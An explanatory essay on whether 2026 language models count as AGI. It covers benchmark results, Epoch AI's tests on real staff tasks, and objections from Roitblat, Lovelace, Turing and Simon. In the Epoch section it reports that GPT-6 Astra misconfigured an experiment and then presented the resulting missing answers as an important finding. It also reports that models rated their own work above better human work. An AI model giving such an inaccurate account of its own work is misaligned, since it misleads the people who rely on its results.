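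Neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold, according to *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a review by the AGI Society, an organisation of AGI researchers. OpenAI's own definitions don't settle the matter. Its charter refers to outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, which a high score on unfamiliar video games can't establish. Elsewhere it has described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked which humans OpenAI meant, at what, and with which tools and memory.

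Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, since an eight-year-old can tie a shoelace and Astra can't. People disagree about whether that should count against a language model.

### Does it matter how a model gets its answers?

GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of games it had never encountered, and AI systems have solved open problems in mathematics. These results count against a common objection to the *Nature* argument, that LLMs are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training text without understanding them. If the objection were right, LLMs should fail at truly new problems. Chen and colleagues complain that some critics make their theory impossible to refute by always predicting failure just beyond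 what the models can currently do.

In *AI and the human mind*, a short reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) makes a better version of the objection, one that doesn't predict any failure. Vannacci argues that people and LLMs aren't comparable black boxes. Scientists don't fully understand how human minds work, and they have no alternative to understanding or intelligence as an explanation for people's intelligent behaviour. Engineers know in outline how LLMs work, because they designed them to predict text. Vannacci thinks this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, without adding understanding or intelligence.

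The two explanations may not compete. Engineers also know how AlphaZero's training works, but people still say that it plays chess well. If neuroscientists could explain every human decision by the firing of neurons, people would still be intelligent. Vannacci grants that AGI may be possible, but he would accept that a system had it only if the system's known mechanism couldn't fully account for its behaviour. Every program's behaviour follows from its mechanism and its inputs, so it is hard to see how any computer could meet that condition.

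In the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that intelligence can't consist in behaviour alone. Legg and Hutter didn't mind if a machine succeeded by looking up answers in a huge table, but Maudlin says that nobody would call such a table intelligent. Besides seeing how other people behave, we also know that they have brains like ours. He compares judging intelligence by behaviour to identifying fruit in a grocery. A quick look is enough, unless you know that many people have been making things that only look like fruit.

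Maudlin is right that the same behaviour is weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine than in a person, but it is still evidence, and hidden tasks can strengthen it. He also thinks that intelligence requires a process suitably like the human one, and that good output alone could never establish that a machine has such a process. Someone who holds this view can accept every test result and still deny that the models are intelligent.

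### Bodies and goals

Chen and colleagues also reject the idea that general intelligence needs a body. They mention Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and imagine an alien known only by radio. We would call both intelligent. They call insisting on a body an "anthropocentric bias".

Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, noticed a problem with this reply. The *Nature* piece defines general intelligence by human tasks, and some of the tasks that people use their brains for involve moving things. The radio alien might be highly intelligent and still not meet that definition. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophical blog post, makes a related complaint, that the *Nature* piece treats "general intelligence" and "AGI" as the same thing, even though a system can be broadly intelligent without covering the whole human range. Few people claim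 that an LLM can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, so this part of the argument is about how to define general intelligence rather than what LLMs can do.

Will Conner, also commenting on Daily Nous, raises a more substantive question about goals. He suggests that a generally intelligent system must carry knowledge from one domain to another, form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. Chen and colleagues concede that LLMs don't set independent goals, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which only had to answer when asked. Conner objects that an oracle can be knowledgeable without being able to cope with a changing situation.

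By late 2026, though, the best models did more than answer questions. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Mollick (2026) describes telling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about parks and water projects before bidding opened. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues, and asked whether it could start sending records requests. Mollick stopped it there, so nobody knows if it could have run the business. It set itself a long series of smaller goals that he hadn't mentioned, but the goal of starting a business came from him.

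### Memory, practice and invention

People keep learning after their education ends, but an LLM's parameters normally stay fixed once its developers release it, so its conversations don't change the network. Developers make up for this by having models keep notes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an experimental feature that lets the model keep notes during long programming jobs and search its earlier work, because repeatedly summarizing that work tends to lose details such as why a repair failed.

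Notes work well for facts and plans, but less well for skills that people learn by practice and can't easily put into words, such as judging when a chart is too cluttered. How far better notes can replace changes to the network itself is an open question. David Duffy, a commenter on Daily Nous, compares the models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, who can't form lasting memories, and says he would still call such patients generally intelligent. That seems fair, but the patients would have great difficulty learning a new job.

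The models also need far more training data than people do. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read less, and would learn and reason better. Chen and colleagues respond that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year. This is true of chess, but if both masters then had to learn Go, we would expect the faster learner to master it much sooner. Slow learning matters little once a system has mastered a task, but AGI is also supposed to handle new tasks, where it matters a great deal.

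Ben Goertzel objects that Astra lacks a creative spark. He uses it in his own work and told Musser that it only does faster what he could do himself. That may well be accurate for his own work, but as a claim about AI in general it is hard to reconcile with the mathematical results of 2026, which include proofs that experts had sought for decades. Mollick saw something similar when he asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model covered all 35 major works on the reading list, and Mollick found no major errors, but its first version was so dull that he called it "a brutal slog", and its second was a children's game with bells. Each time, the model fixed the problem within minutes, but only after he had pointed it out.

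Factual errors have become less common. OpenAI reports a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra on an internal test, down from 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Chen and colleagues note that people have false memories too. Still, as another Daily Nous commenter observed, a good professor can usually tell you roughly where their knowledge runs out, and this makes a person's mistakes easier to guard against.

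### Ten tasks and a bet

In December 2024 the critic Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, listed ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* and agreed that success at eight of them would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

| Standard | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; understand a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn a new video game within hours |
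| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most capable people | Write Pulitzer-level books; write Oscar-level screenplays; make Nobel-level discoveries; convert published proofs into a form that a computer can check |

If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. Ten completely separate systems wouldn't count, but developers may do some tailoring for each task, using up to about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they didn't want the bet to depend on robot hardware.

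The test is much harder than its first row suggests. A system that could do everything except prize-winning writing and Nobel-level science would complete seven tasks and fail. Nearly every human would fail too. Passing would therefore be good evidence of generality, but a system could fail and still have the range of an ordinary person.

At the end of 2025, *2025 in AI predictions* judged that AI could perhaps manage the reading task but not four of the ten tasks. The models have improved a lot since. OpenAI has used Astra to put a long mathematical proof into checkable form, but the bet requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas. On new video games, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Astra won 35% of its runs at the hardest setting of *Slay the Spire 2*, a strategy game released that year. Top human players win about 95%, but the bet requires only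 learning the basics and solving some original puzzles. The judges have not yet ruled on any of this.

The AGI Society compared Astra with a longer list of proposed tests, including Wozniak's coffee test, earning a degree as a robot student, and Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which a machine has to do the jobs that people get paid for. The comparison is incomplete because the only evidence on Turing's game comes from earlier GPT models, and nobody has tried Astra on several of the other tests. The society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow came from a stronger internal model, and Astra only helped to check it, so the proof isn't evidence about Astra's own range of abilities.

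### Real work at Epoch

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI ran a test closer to Nilsson's idea, giving six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work. The tasks covered five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and planning experiments. Mantell and Stewart explain that each model got about the same background information as a new employee, along with a workspace and a Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

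Staff graded the results with rubrics, which list what good work should contain. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the items on average. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece if an employee had handed it in. Meeting 65% of the items doesn't mean the models could do 65% of the job, because somebody has to redo a report that meets 13 of 20 items but draws the wrong conclusion.

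In a pilot experiment on other models, Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models' abilities. Astra could easily do the necessary programming, but it did not check its own set-up for the fault, as a careful researcher would have done first. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a crowded chart.

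Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Two Claude models did match a contractor's work on analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the key findings. They also rated their own work above better work by people, which helps explain why they didn't improve their own.

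These are a few tasks from one small organisation, and a new employee would normally get comments on a first draft. The scores also exclude a basic chart-making task, which Epoch dropped from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one try. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Dropping tasks that models can already do makes the models look further from doing the whole job than they are.

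Results from paid freelance projects support the same conclusion. In the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare an AI agent's work with a professional's on projects such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the index began. Better harnesses account for some of that rise. Fable 5 is older than the models in Epoch's November test, so the best current score is probably higher.

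### Why averages mislead

Benchmark scores show the same "jagged" profile that DeepMind's researchers described. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. These scores are hard to compare, because 41% may be a good score on a very hard test. Epoch's study is more useful here because it compares every task with what its own employees would have to produce.

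An average can conceal weaknesses that decide whether a job gets done. Suppose a job has five steps, all of which must succeed, and the steps don't affect one another. The chance of finishing is

P(finish) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

If a job has five steps that must all succeed, a worker with an 82% chance at each step finishes about 37% of jobs (0.82⁵). A worker who never fails at four of the steps but has a 10% chance at the other also averages 82%, yet finishes only 10% of jobs. For any given average, the chance of finishing is highest when the worker is equally reliable at every step. A model that is brilliant at most steps can therefore be a poor replacement for an employee who is competent at all of them, although it may be a very good assistant if a person takes over the weak step.

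Overall rankings have the same drawback. Epoch merges many benchmarks into one index, and Hong reports that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top it, yet they were 17 points apart when tested on Epoch's own work. Lee showed in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led the index overall and in mathematics when it came out, but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first across 206 tasks in fields from chip design to law, but they still call it bad at software engineering.

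### Are people any more even?

Human ability is also uneven when measured against everything people can do. Most lawyers couldn't solve a single FrontierMath problem, and many mathematicians would write a bad contract. Nobody could read the agendas of 201 local governments in an afternoon. Chen and colleagues are right that no individual would meet a standard of expert performance in every field.

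But a person's gaps are in different places from Astra's. People are mostly weak in subjects they haven't studied, and they can usually become adequate at one of them with some months of practice. Psychologists have known for more than a century that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. An employer who meets someone able to design an experiment can reasonably assume that this person would notice if a fifth of the data were missing. That assumption was wrong for Astra, whose weaknesses can appear in the same task as its strengths, and an employer can't easily predict them from an interview or a test score.

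Mollick defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, which leaves out physical work and most dealings with other people. Even by that limited definition, he calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. He adds that its remaining faults are no longer simple errors and have become hard to describe. With the Auden course, he couldn't always tell whether the model had shown poor taste or he had failed to say what he wanted.

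### Facts and words

Even the critics don't treat these models as narrow in the way that a chess engine like Stockfish is. Goertzel uses one for his own research. Epoch's staff asked the same model to design a chart, build a tool and plan an experiment, none of which Stockfish could attempt, and found all of the results worth grading.

Some of the remaining disagreements are factual, and further work could resolve them. Epoch can repeat its test until a model meets the employee standard or stops improving. Researchers can find out whether a model with good notes gets better at a job over six months, as a person would. They can also find out how much of a model's success with new problems comes from practice on similar ones.

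Those results would not settle every disagreement, because no experiment can determine whether a system needs a body, goals that nobody gave it, or a way of thinking that resembles ours to count as AGI. Conner's objection mixes a factual question with one about definition. The factual question is whether LLMs can form new goals in an unfamiliar situation, and Mollick's newsletter is some evidence that they can. The other is whether general intelligence requires goals that don't originate in anyone's request, which depends on how we choose to define the term.

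If AGI means handling about the same range of cognitive tasks as people, the best models of 2026 come close in range but not in reliability. They can attempt nearly any task a person can do at a computer, including many new ones. Evidence from Epoch suggests that they can't yet be relied on to finish most of these tasks without help.

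## Does the intelligence of an AI system belong to the people who built it?

When Epoch AI tested the leading models on its own work, its staff chose the tasks, wrote the instructions and decided what counted as a good result. Engineers had designed the models, and millions of people had written the text used to train them. Someone could therefore accept the models' scores and still say that the intelligence behind them was human.

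That objection can mean any of three things:

- Credit: the people who built a system, or whose work it learned from, deserve the credit for what it does.
- Dependence: the system works only as long as people keep structuring its problems, which means deciding what the problem is, how to represent it and what would count as solving it.
- Impossibility: no machine could ever do that structuring itself.

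Only the impossibility claim implies that AGI will never arrive. The credit claim could be true even of a machine that did every human job, just as a coach can deserve credit for a champion's win. The dependence claim could be true now and false in ten years. These claims are easy to confuse because the same facts about how people build AI seem to support all of them.

### Lovelace's objection

The objection predates electronic computers. In the 1830s Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that would have followed instructions on punched cards, but he never finished building it. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

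Lovelace was warning readers against exaggerated ideas of the Analytical Engine. In her main example, she worked out how it could calculate the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in many parts of mathematics, and found that the same 25 operation cards would be enough however far the sequence was continued. The engine could therefore calculate numbers that nobody knew in advance, but only if somebody knew the method.

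The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) took up Lovelace's remark a century later. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that it didn't rule out a machine that could learn, because she only lacked evidence that such a machine was possible. He added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so it could imitate any digital machine if it had enough storage and speed and the right program. If any digital machine could originate something, the engine could too.

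Turing then answered two variants of the objection. The first was that a machine could never do anything really new. He replied that nobody can be certain their own original work wasn't "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". The second was that a machine could never surprise us. Turing said machines often surprised him, mostly because he had calculated too hastily what they would do. He thought people overlooked this because they assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences.

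Surprise is a weak test, since a program that prints random digits is surprising too. In a better reply, Turing suggested that engineers program something like a child's mind and educate it, instead of programming an adult mind. They would see how well one "child machine" learned, then change it and try again, using their own judgement in place of natural selection. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the pupil, so it would be strange to say that the machine could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

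It seems paradoxical that a computer can learn when it follows fixed rules. Turing's answer was that some rules stay fixed while others, meant to be temporary, change. In a neural network, gradient descent is the fixed rule and the parameters change. Lovelace's remark is still true of gradient descent, which people know how to order a computer to perform, but nobody would know how to write down the billions of parameter values it produces.

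### The programmer's intelligence and the program's

Chollet accepts skill at chess as a sign of wider ability in people, who have to learn the game, but not in machines. He explains this by distinguishing the process of intelligence from its product. The process is the thinking of the researchers who build a program like Deep Blue, and the program is the product.

Chollet's clearest example is an engineer who looks at one kind of puzzle from an IQ test, works out a method and writes it as code. The program can now solve those puzzles, but Chollet calls it "no more intelligent than the ink and paper" used to write a proof. The engineer can work out another method for a different kind of puzzle, but the program can't.

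Chollet uses this distinction to answer an old complaint from AI researchers. The writer Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something clever, critics said that it wasn't really thinking. Researchers have often felt that the critics were changing the standard. Chollet thinks this complaint confuses the process with the product. In his view, the critics had assumed that only a general thinker could play good chess, and they were right to withdraw their praise once they learned how a chess program did it.

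He allows that a machine that learns "may be" intelligent, though skill alone doesn't prove it. He asks for developer-aware generalisation because success at a problem the developers hadn't met can't simply come from their thinking about it. AlphaZero is a mixed case by this standard. People gave it the rules and the reward, but the process that discovered how to play well ran inside the machine.

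### Roitblat's argument

The data scientist Herbert Roitblat has developed the objection furthest. In his 2020 book *Algorithms Are Not Enough*, which TechTalks' *Why AI can't solve unknown problems* quotes at length, he argues that AI works because designers have simplified problems until computers can handle them, and that a general intelligence would have to "define and structure" problems for itself.

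The argument starts by distinguishing well-structured problems, such as chess, from ill-structured ones. Roitblat treats training a neural network as well structured too. The states are the possible parameter settings, each move is a small adjustment to them, and the score L measures success. Gradient descent searches for a path through a space that people have already defined.

Many problems outside games come with none of this. Venice floods, for example, and people could raise the city, build barriers at the entrances to its lagoon or try to limit climate change. Each choice creates a different problem with a different test of success, and it may be hard to tell afterwards whether the solution worked. Roitblat accepts that dealing with climate change may be too much to ask of a machine, but people face smaller problems of this kind every day. A parent whose child has become unhappy at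 school has to work out what the problem is before trying to solve it.

When people apply AI to an ill-structured problem, they usually turn it into a well-structured one first, and solving the simpler version may not solve the original. Roitblat compares this to E = mc², which anyone who has passed high-school algebra can use to calculate E. Einstein's achievement was to formulate the equation.

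Roitblat concludes that a system isn't general as long as it relies on people to structure its problems, because structuring problems is one of the things people do. This reasoning is sound if current systems rely on people in this way, but its conclusion applies only to current systems.

### What people supply

Roitblat lists 17 things that people contribute when a generative model solves a problem. They fall into five groups, which differ in how often people have to contribute them:

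| Part of the work | What people supply | When |
|---|---|---|
| The network | Number of layers, types of layers, connection patterns, activation functions (the function f in each unit), number of attention heads (the parts that relate words to one another), context size (how much text the model can take in at once) | Once for each model |
| The text | Training data, the representation of words as tokens and vectors | Once for each model |
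| The training | The training task, the regimen for each layer, the method of adjusting parameters, the measures of progress | Once for each model |
| The feedback | People's ratings of answers, the rules for changing parameters in response | Once for each model, or in occasional rounds |
| The use | The choice of problem, the prompt, the temperature (how random the output is) and similar settings | Potentially every time |

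The only item he lists on the machine's side is adjusting the parameters through gradient descent. He says a model can't be generally intelligent until it overcomes its "anthropogenic debt", the human share, by creating its own representations and tests of success. He compares a model that hasn't done this to someone who drives to within a few feet of a marathon's finish line and walks across.

Counting the items on each side may overstate the human share, because the number of attention heads is one number, while the machine's single item covers billions of numbers. Roitblat answers that people did the conceptually difficult part. That is fair for backpropagation, which several people had to invent before networks with many layers became practical, but less convincing for a setting like temperature, which a user can vary to see what works.

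Roitblat's list also leaves out what a trained model does when someone uses it. Gradient descent was over by the time GPT-6 Astra played the ARC-AGI-3 games, but the model still had to decide which action to try next and what the result meant.

The contributions in the last row matter most for generality. People need parents and teachers, and nobody thinks this makes them narrow. A system that needed people only to build it would not be narrow for that reason either, but one that needed them to set up each new kind of problem would not be general.

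### The mutilated checkerboard

Roitblat thinks that some problems can't be solved by small steps towards a goal. One of his examples uses a checkerboard of 64 squares, 32 red and 32 black. A domino covers two neighbouring squares, so 32 dominoes can cover the board. Suppose someone cuts off two diagonally opposite corners. The 62 remaining squares have the same area as 31 dominoes, but can 31 dominoes cover them?

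One could try arrangements one after another. That would take a person far too long, since even the complete board has more than 12 million possible coverings. It is much quicker to look at the colours. Diagonally opposite corners are the same colour, so if both were red, the board now has

- 32 − 2 = 30 red squares
- 32 black squares

Neighbouring squares always differ in colour, so each domino must cover one red square and one black one. Thirty-one dominoes would cover 31 of each, but the board has 30 red squares and 32 black ones, so no arrangement can work.

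The same argument applies to larger boards. If a board has n squares on each side and n is even, removing opposite corners leaves n²/2 − 2 squares of one colour and n²/2 of the other, so dominoes cannot cover it. Someone who had checked every arrangement on the ordinary board would have to start again for a ten-by-ten board.

Roitblat calls this an insight problem, a problem that becomes easy only when the solver finds a new way to represent it. *AI Is No Match for the Quirks of Human Intelligence*, an extract adapted from his 2020 book, gives several others. In a puzzle from 1931, a person has to tie together two hanging strings that are too far apart to reach at the same time. The solution is to tie a tool such as a screwdriver to one string and swing it like a pendulum. Until the person thinks of the screwdriver as a weight, they cannot tell whether they are getting closer to a solution,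 and most machine learning needs that information.

Roitblat predicted in 2025 that the models of the time could report insights that people had already published, but couldn't solve an insight problem with no known answer. The AI proofs of long-open mathematical problems in 2026 are strong evidence against this as a limit on AI. But they don't show that machines can do without people, because people had already stated the problems and a proof has a clear test of success.

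### Simon's opposite conclusion

Roitblat takes the distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems from Herbert Simon's *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). But Simon argued in that paper that there is no real boundary between the two, and no reason to think AI needs new kinds of processes to deal with ill-structured problems.

Even his examples of well-structured problems are partly ill-structured. Choosing one chess move is well structured if the player only has to pick the move that a formula scores highest. A whole game is less so, because the opponent's unexpected moves keep changing the problem. Proving a theorem also becomes less well structured when the solver can use ideas that weren't in the original statement, such as colouring the squares of a plain board to solve the domino puzzle.

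An architect designing an original house is at the other extreme. There is no definite test of a good design at the start, and nobody could list all the possible structures and materials, which for Simon include marble, ice and camel hides. Simon thought the architect was still doing ordinary problem solving, because a problem will look ill structured whenever the solver works one step at a time and draws on a very large store of potentially relevant information.

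Simon shared Roitblat's main observation, writing that much of the effort of problem solving goes into structuring problems, and only a fraction into solving them afterwards. The two men disagree about whether structuring needs something computers don't yet have. Simon was partly making a forecast, because in 1973 he had no program that could design a house from a vague request. But his description of a solver with a vast store of possibly relevant information fits an LLM rather well.

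### A program for Bongard problems

Roitblat's best case against a particular program involves puzzles that Mikhail Bongard devised for research on computer vision. Each puzzle shows six simple drawings on the left and six on the right. All the drawings on the left share some feature, such as large shapes, that none on the right have, and the solver has to say what it is. The feature could be almost any visual relation, so nobody can list the possible answers in advance.

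In 2018 a programmer named Kharagorgiev got a neural network to solve a version of these puzzles. He trained it on a million images made from 24 kinds of basic shape. He then gave it five drawings from each group and had it choose which of two further drawings belonged on the left. The test didn't require a description of the feature, and random guessing would be right half the time.

Roitblat concludes that the system's intelligence comes "largely from Kharagorgiev, himself". This seems right, because the simplification removed what makes the original puzzles interesting. Kharagorgiev openly described his result as success on a "simplified" form of the problem. But this conclusion about one program can't be applied to every program. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize gave the models neither rules nor a goal, so the set-up contained much less of the answer.

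### Large models as cultural technologies

Roitblat gives most of the credit to designers, writing in his book that the "real genius" of deep learning comes from how people design the system. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) credits a much larger group. It argues that the models' success depends on libraries, the web, the people who rate answers and the people who use the models, and that the algorithms are not really the key.

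Farrell and Shalizi see a large model as a way for people to use what other people know, like writing, print and libraries. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and millions of other letter writers. In *AI as social technology* (2026), they add that researchers with access to the model and its training text can trace some of what it produces back to individual sources.

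Farrell and colleagues also compare large models to markets. A price condenses information about what thousands of producers can make and what buyers want, and a shopper can use it without knowing any of that. This process loses much of the detail, as a model does when it condenses its training text. The researchers expect models to be most accurate in common situations and least accurate in rare or new ones, which is consistent with the illegal moves that language models made in unfamiliar chess positions.

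People also contribute by rating answers. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second network learns to give each answer a score r so that

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores one point more than B, for example, the formula predicts that raters will prefer A about 73% of the time. Developers then train the LLM to produce answers that get high scores. The second network can score answers that nobody has rated, so developers can apply human judgement to far more answers than people looked at.

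But the ratings can't supply much of the model's knowledge. Turing noticed that a pupil taught only by rewards and punishments can't receive more information than the number of rewards and punishments given. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, so a million choices would carry at most a million bits, about the size of a plain text file of 20,000 words. Nearly everything else has to come from the training text or from what the model works out.

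The comparison with markets diminishes AI models less than it first seems to. Farrell and colleagues say that prices depend on what individuals know but also go beyond it. Nobody in a market knew the right price before the market produced it. A system that reorganises human knowledge can likewise produce something that none of its contributors had.

Farrell and colleagues make the sharper claim that large models aren't agents and that making them bigger won't change this. People and other animals act in a changing world, revise their picture of it and form new goals, while a library catalogue does none of this. The contrast between agents and models was clearer when they published the article in March 2025 than it is now that Claude Fable 5.2 has chosen and started a newsletter business. The model needed tools and a harness to do that, so Farrell and colleagues could still say that size alone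 wasn't enough.

### Evolution and schooling

Inherited structure doesn't rule out intelligence, since people don't start from nothing either. Chollet notes that most intelligent systems, including humans and animals, combine much built-in knowledge with experience. Evolution supplied the built-in part, and other people supply much of the experience. Someone who solves the domino puzzle may have learned the colouring argument at school. Roitblat himself writes that slow, deliberate thinking requires "cognitive inventions", which people mostly learn from others.

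An AI system has identifiable designers, whereas evolution isn't a person and can't claim credit for anyone's ideas. This difference supports crediting the designers with the system's intelligence, but not the claim that machines can never structure their own problems. Evolution understood nothing about problems, yet it produced creatures that can structure their own. This shows that the ability can come from a process that lacks it, though it doesn't prove that engineers can produce it in machines.

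Roitblat's answer, in the passages that TechTalks quotes, is that intelligent people benefit from structured instruction but can also recognise that a problem exists, define it, notice what they don't know and look for the missing information. His objection is the dependence claim, that machines can't go on without their teachers, and not that they have teachers at all.

### Who is solving the problem?

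Where an ability came from doesn't settle who is using it now. A surgeon learned from other surgeons, but she is the one operating. The marathon comparison works only if there is a single race and the builders have covered most of the distance. A trained model is given many problems after its builders have finished, and they haven't solved any part of most of them.

Simon and Allen Newell had a similar reply to people who said that the "real" problem solving was over once someone had structured a problem. If that were true, only the first in a series of similar tasks would be a problem for the person doing them, since the rest would have the same structure, but someone who has done one crossword still has to solve the next.

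The reply also applies to one of Roitblat's own examples. In 2024 Goh and colleagues compared an LLM's medical diagnoses with those of doctors, some of whom could use the same LLM. The LLM did better on its own, but the researchers had spent a long time developing its prompt, while the doctors wrote theirs in a few minutes. Roitblat concludes that the difference in intelligence came from the prompt writer. That may well explain why the LLM did better alone than when doctors used it, but the prompt didn't contain the diagnoses, and the model still had to work out each case.

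A system can do its own work without being intelligent, though. A pocket calculator does its own arithmetic, but it is still narrow. To find out whether a system is general, we need to know how different the problems it can solve are from the ones its builders prepared it for.

### What training adds

Roitblat describes the machine's contribution as adjusting numbers. Many researchers would reply that the numbers come to represent things, such as the edge of an object or the subject of a sentence, and that nobody put those representations there. Roitblat rejects this reply. He says that a network's structure "determines what representations it can derive from its inputs", so the people who chose the structure also determined which representations the network could form.

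A small example shows how far that is true. Suppose a network has to say yes when exactly one of two switches is on. A single unit adds up w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, where each x is 1 if the switch is on and 0 if it is off, and says yes if the total is above zero. It would need all of these to hold:

- Only switch 1 on, answer yes: w₁ + b > 0
- Only switch 2 on, answer yes: w₂ + b > 0
- Both off, answer no: b ≤ 0
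- Both on, answer no: w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the two "yes" lines gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, while adding the two "no" lines gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These can't both be true, so no amount of training will teach a single unit this task. Roitblat is right that the structure sets a limit, and people had to find a way past it by training networks with more layers.

One more layer makes the task easy. One unit can detect that at least one switch is on, another can detect that both are on, and a final unit can output yes if only the first condition holds. Training can find these weights from examples, without anyone specifying that "at least one" and "both" are useful ideas. The same network can learn a different rule from different examples. People chose the range of rules the network could represent, and training determined which one it learned.

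In a large network the gap between the two is enormous. Farrell and Shalizi, who stress the human sources of LLMs, write in *AI as social technology* that some of a network's internal representations may not correspond to any human concept, in which case people can't have supplied them. They also say that getting these models to work well is more like "alchemy" than reproducible technique, so the designers don't fully understand the structure they are supposed to have put in.

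But people still decide what a network learns, even when it learns its own representations. In the switch example, they decided which answers were right. Roitblat told TechTalks that newer methods produce more powerful problem solvers but don't address where the space they search comes from. His point holds better for the goal and the test of success than for the representations.

### From dependence to impossibility

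Someone might argue that AGI will never arrive because a machine's ability to structure problems always comes from people. If engineers build a machine that can structure its own problems, they will have designed how it does so, which makes the structuring really theirs. If that machine designs another, the second inherits the engineers' work too, and so does every later machine in the chain.

That is true, but it only supports the credit claim. Every living person also descends from creatures that couldn't think at all, yet people can think. A machine that people built can still be general if it can handle new kinds of problems without their help.

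Turing described this possibility with a comparison from nuclear physics. A neutron that enters a small atomic pile causes a disturbance that soon dies away, but if the pile is large enough, the disturbance grows. He thought most human minds were like the small pile, producing less than one new idea for each idea they received, while a few could turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made "supercritical" in the same way. He didn't claim to have shown that it could, and called his comparisons "recitations tending to produce belief".

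The writers who put most weight on the human contribution leave open whether machines will always need it. Roitblat allows that general intelligence may be achievable, but warns that the inventions it needs "may never be made". Once the necessary insights exist, he thinks, it might be only a small step away. He told TechTalks that AI's flaws tend to come from its creators rather than from anything inherent in computation, and that he expected those flaws to lessen. Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why an artificial system couldn't form and revise its own picture of the world, since human brains do it.

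To argue that AGI is impossible, someone would have to identify a part of the builders' work that no machine could take over. The items on Roitblat's list are good candidates because most of them can be tested separately. Researchers can let a machine choose the training data, design the network or write the prompt, and see whether the resulting system is worse.

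## Can AI do the work of its own builders?

Someone who builds an AI model has to decide what to improve, think of a way to improve it, write and run the code, and judge whether the change worked. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty such tasks in six groups, which run from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. It rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. OpenAI sorts its researchers' use of AI agents into the same six groups.

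### Choosing and framing problems

AI companies describe the first of these steps in ways that seem to conflict. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text its agents produced. But Anthropic said in June that people made only a single-digit percentage of its directional decisions, according to The Decoder.

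Both accounts may be accurate. A simple count treats choosing the next experiment and choosing the purpose of a whole model as equal, and a company makes far more choices of the first kind. Anthropic also said that Claude could handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, which suggests that people still make the shifts. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* that agents at the lab control some of the computing budget and decide which experiments to run for the next Gemini model. The lab hasn't disclosed how large their share of the budget is.

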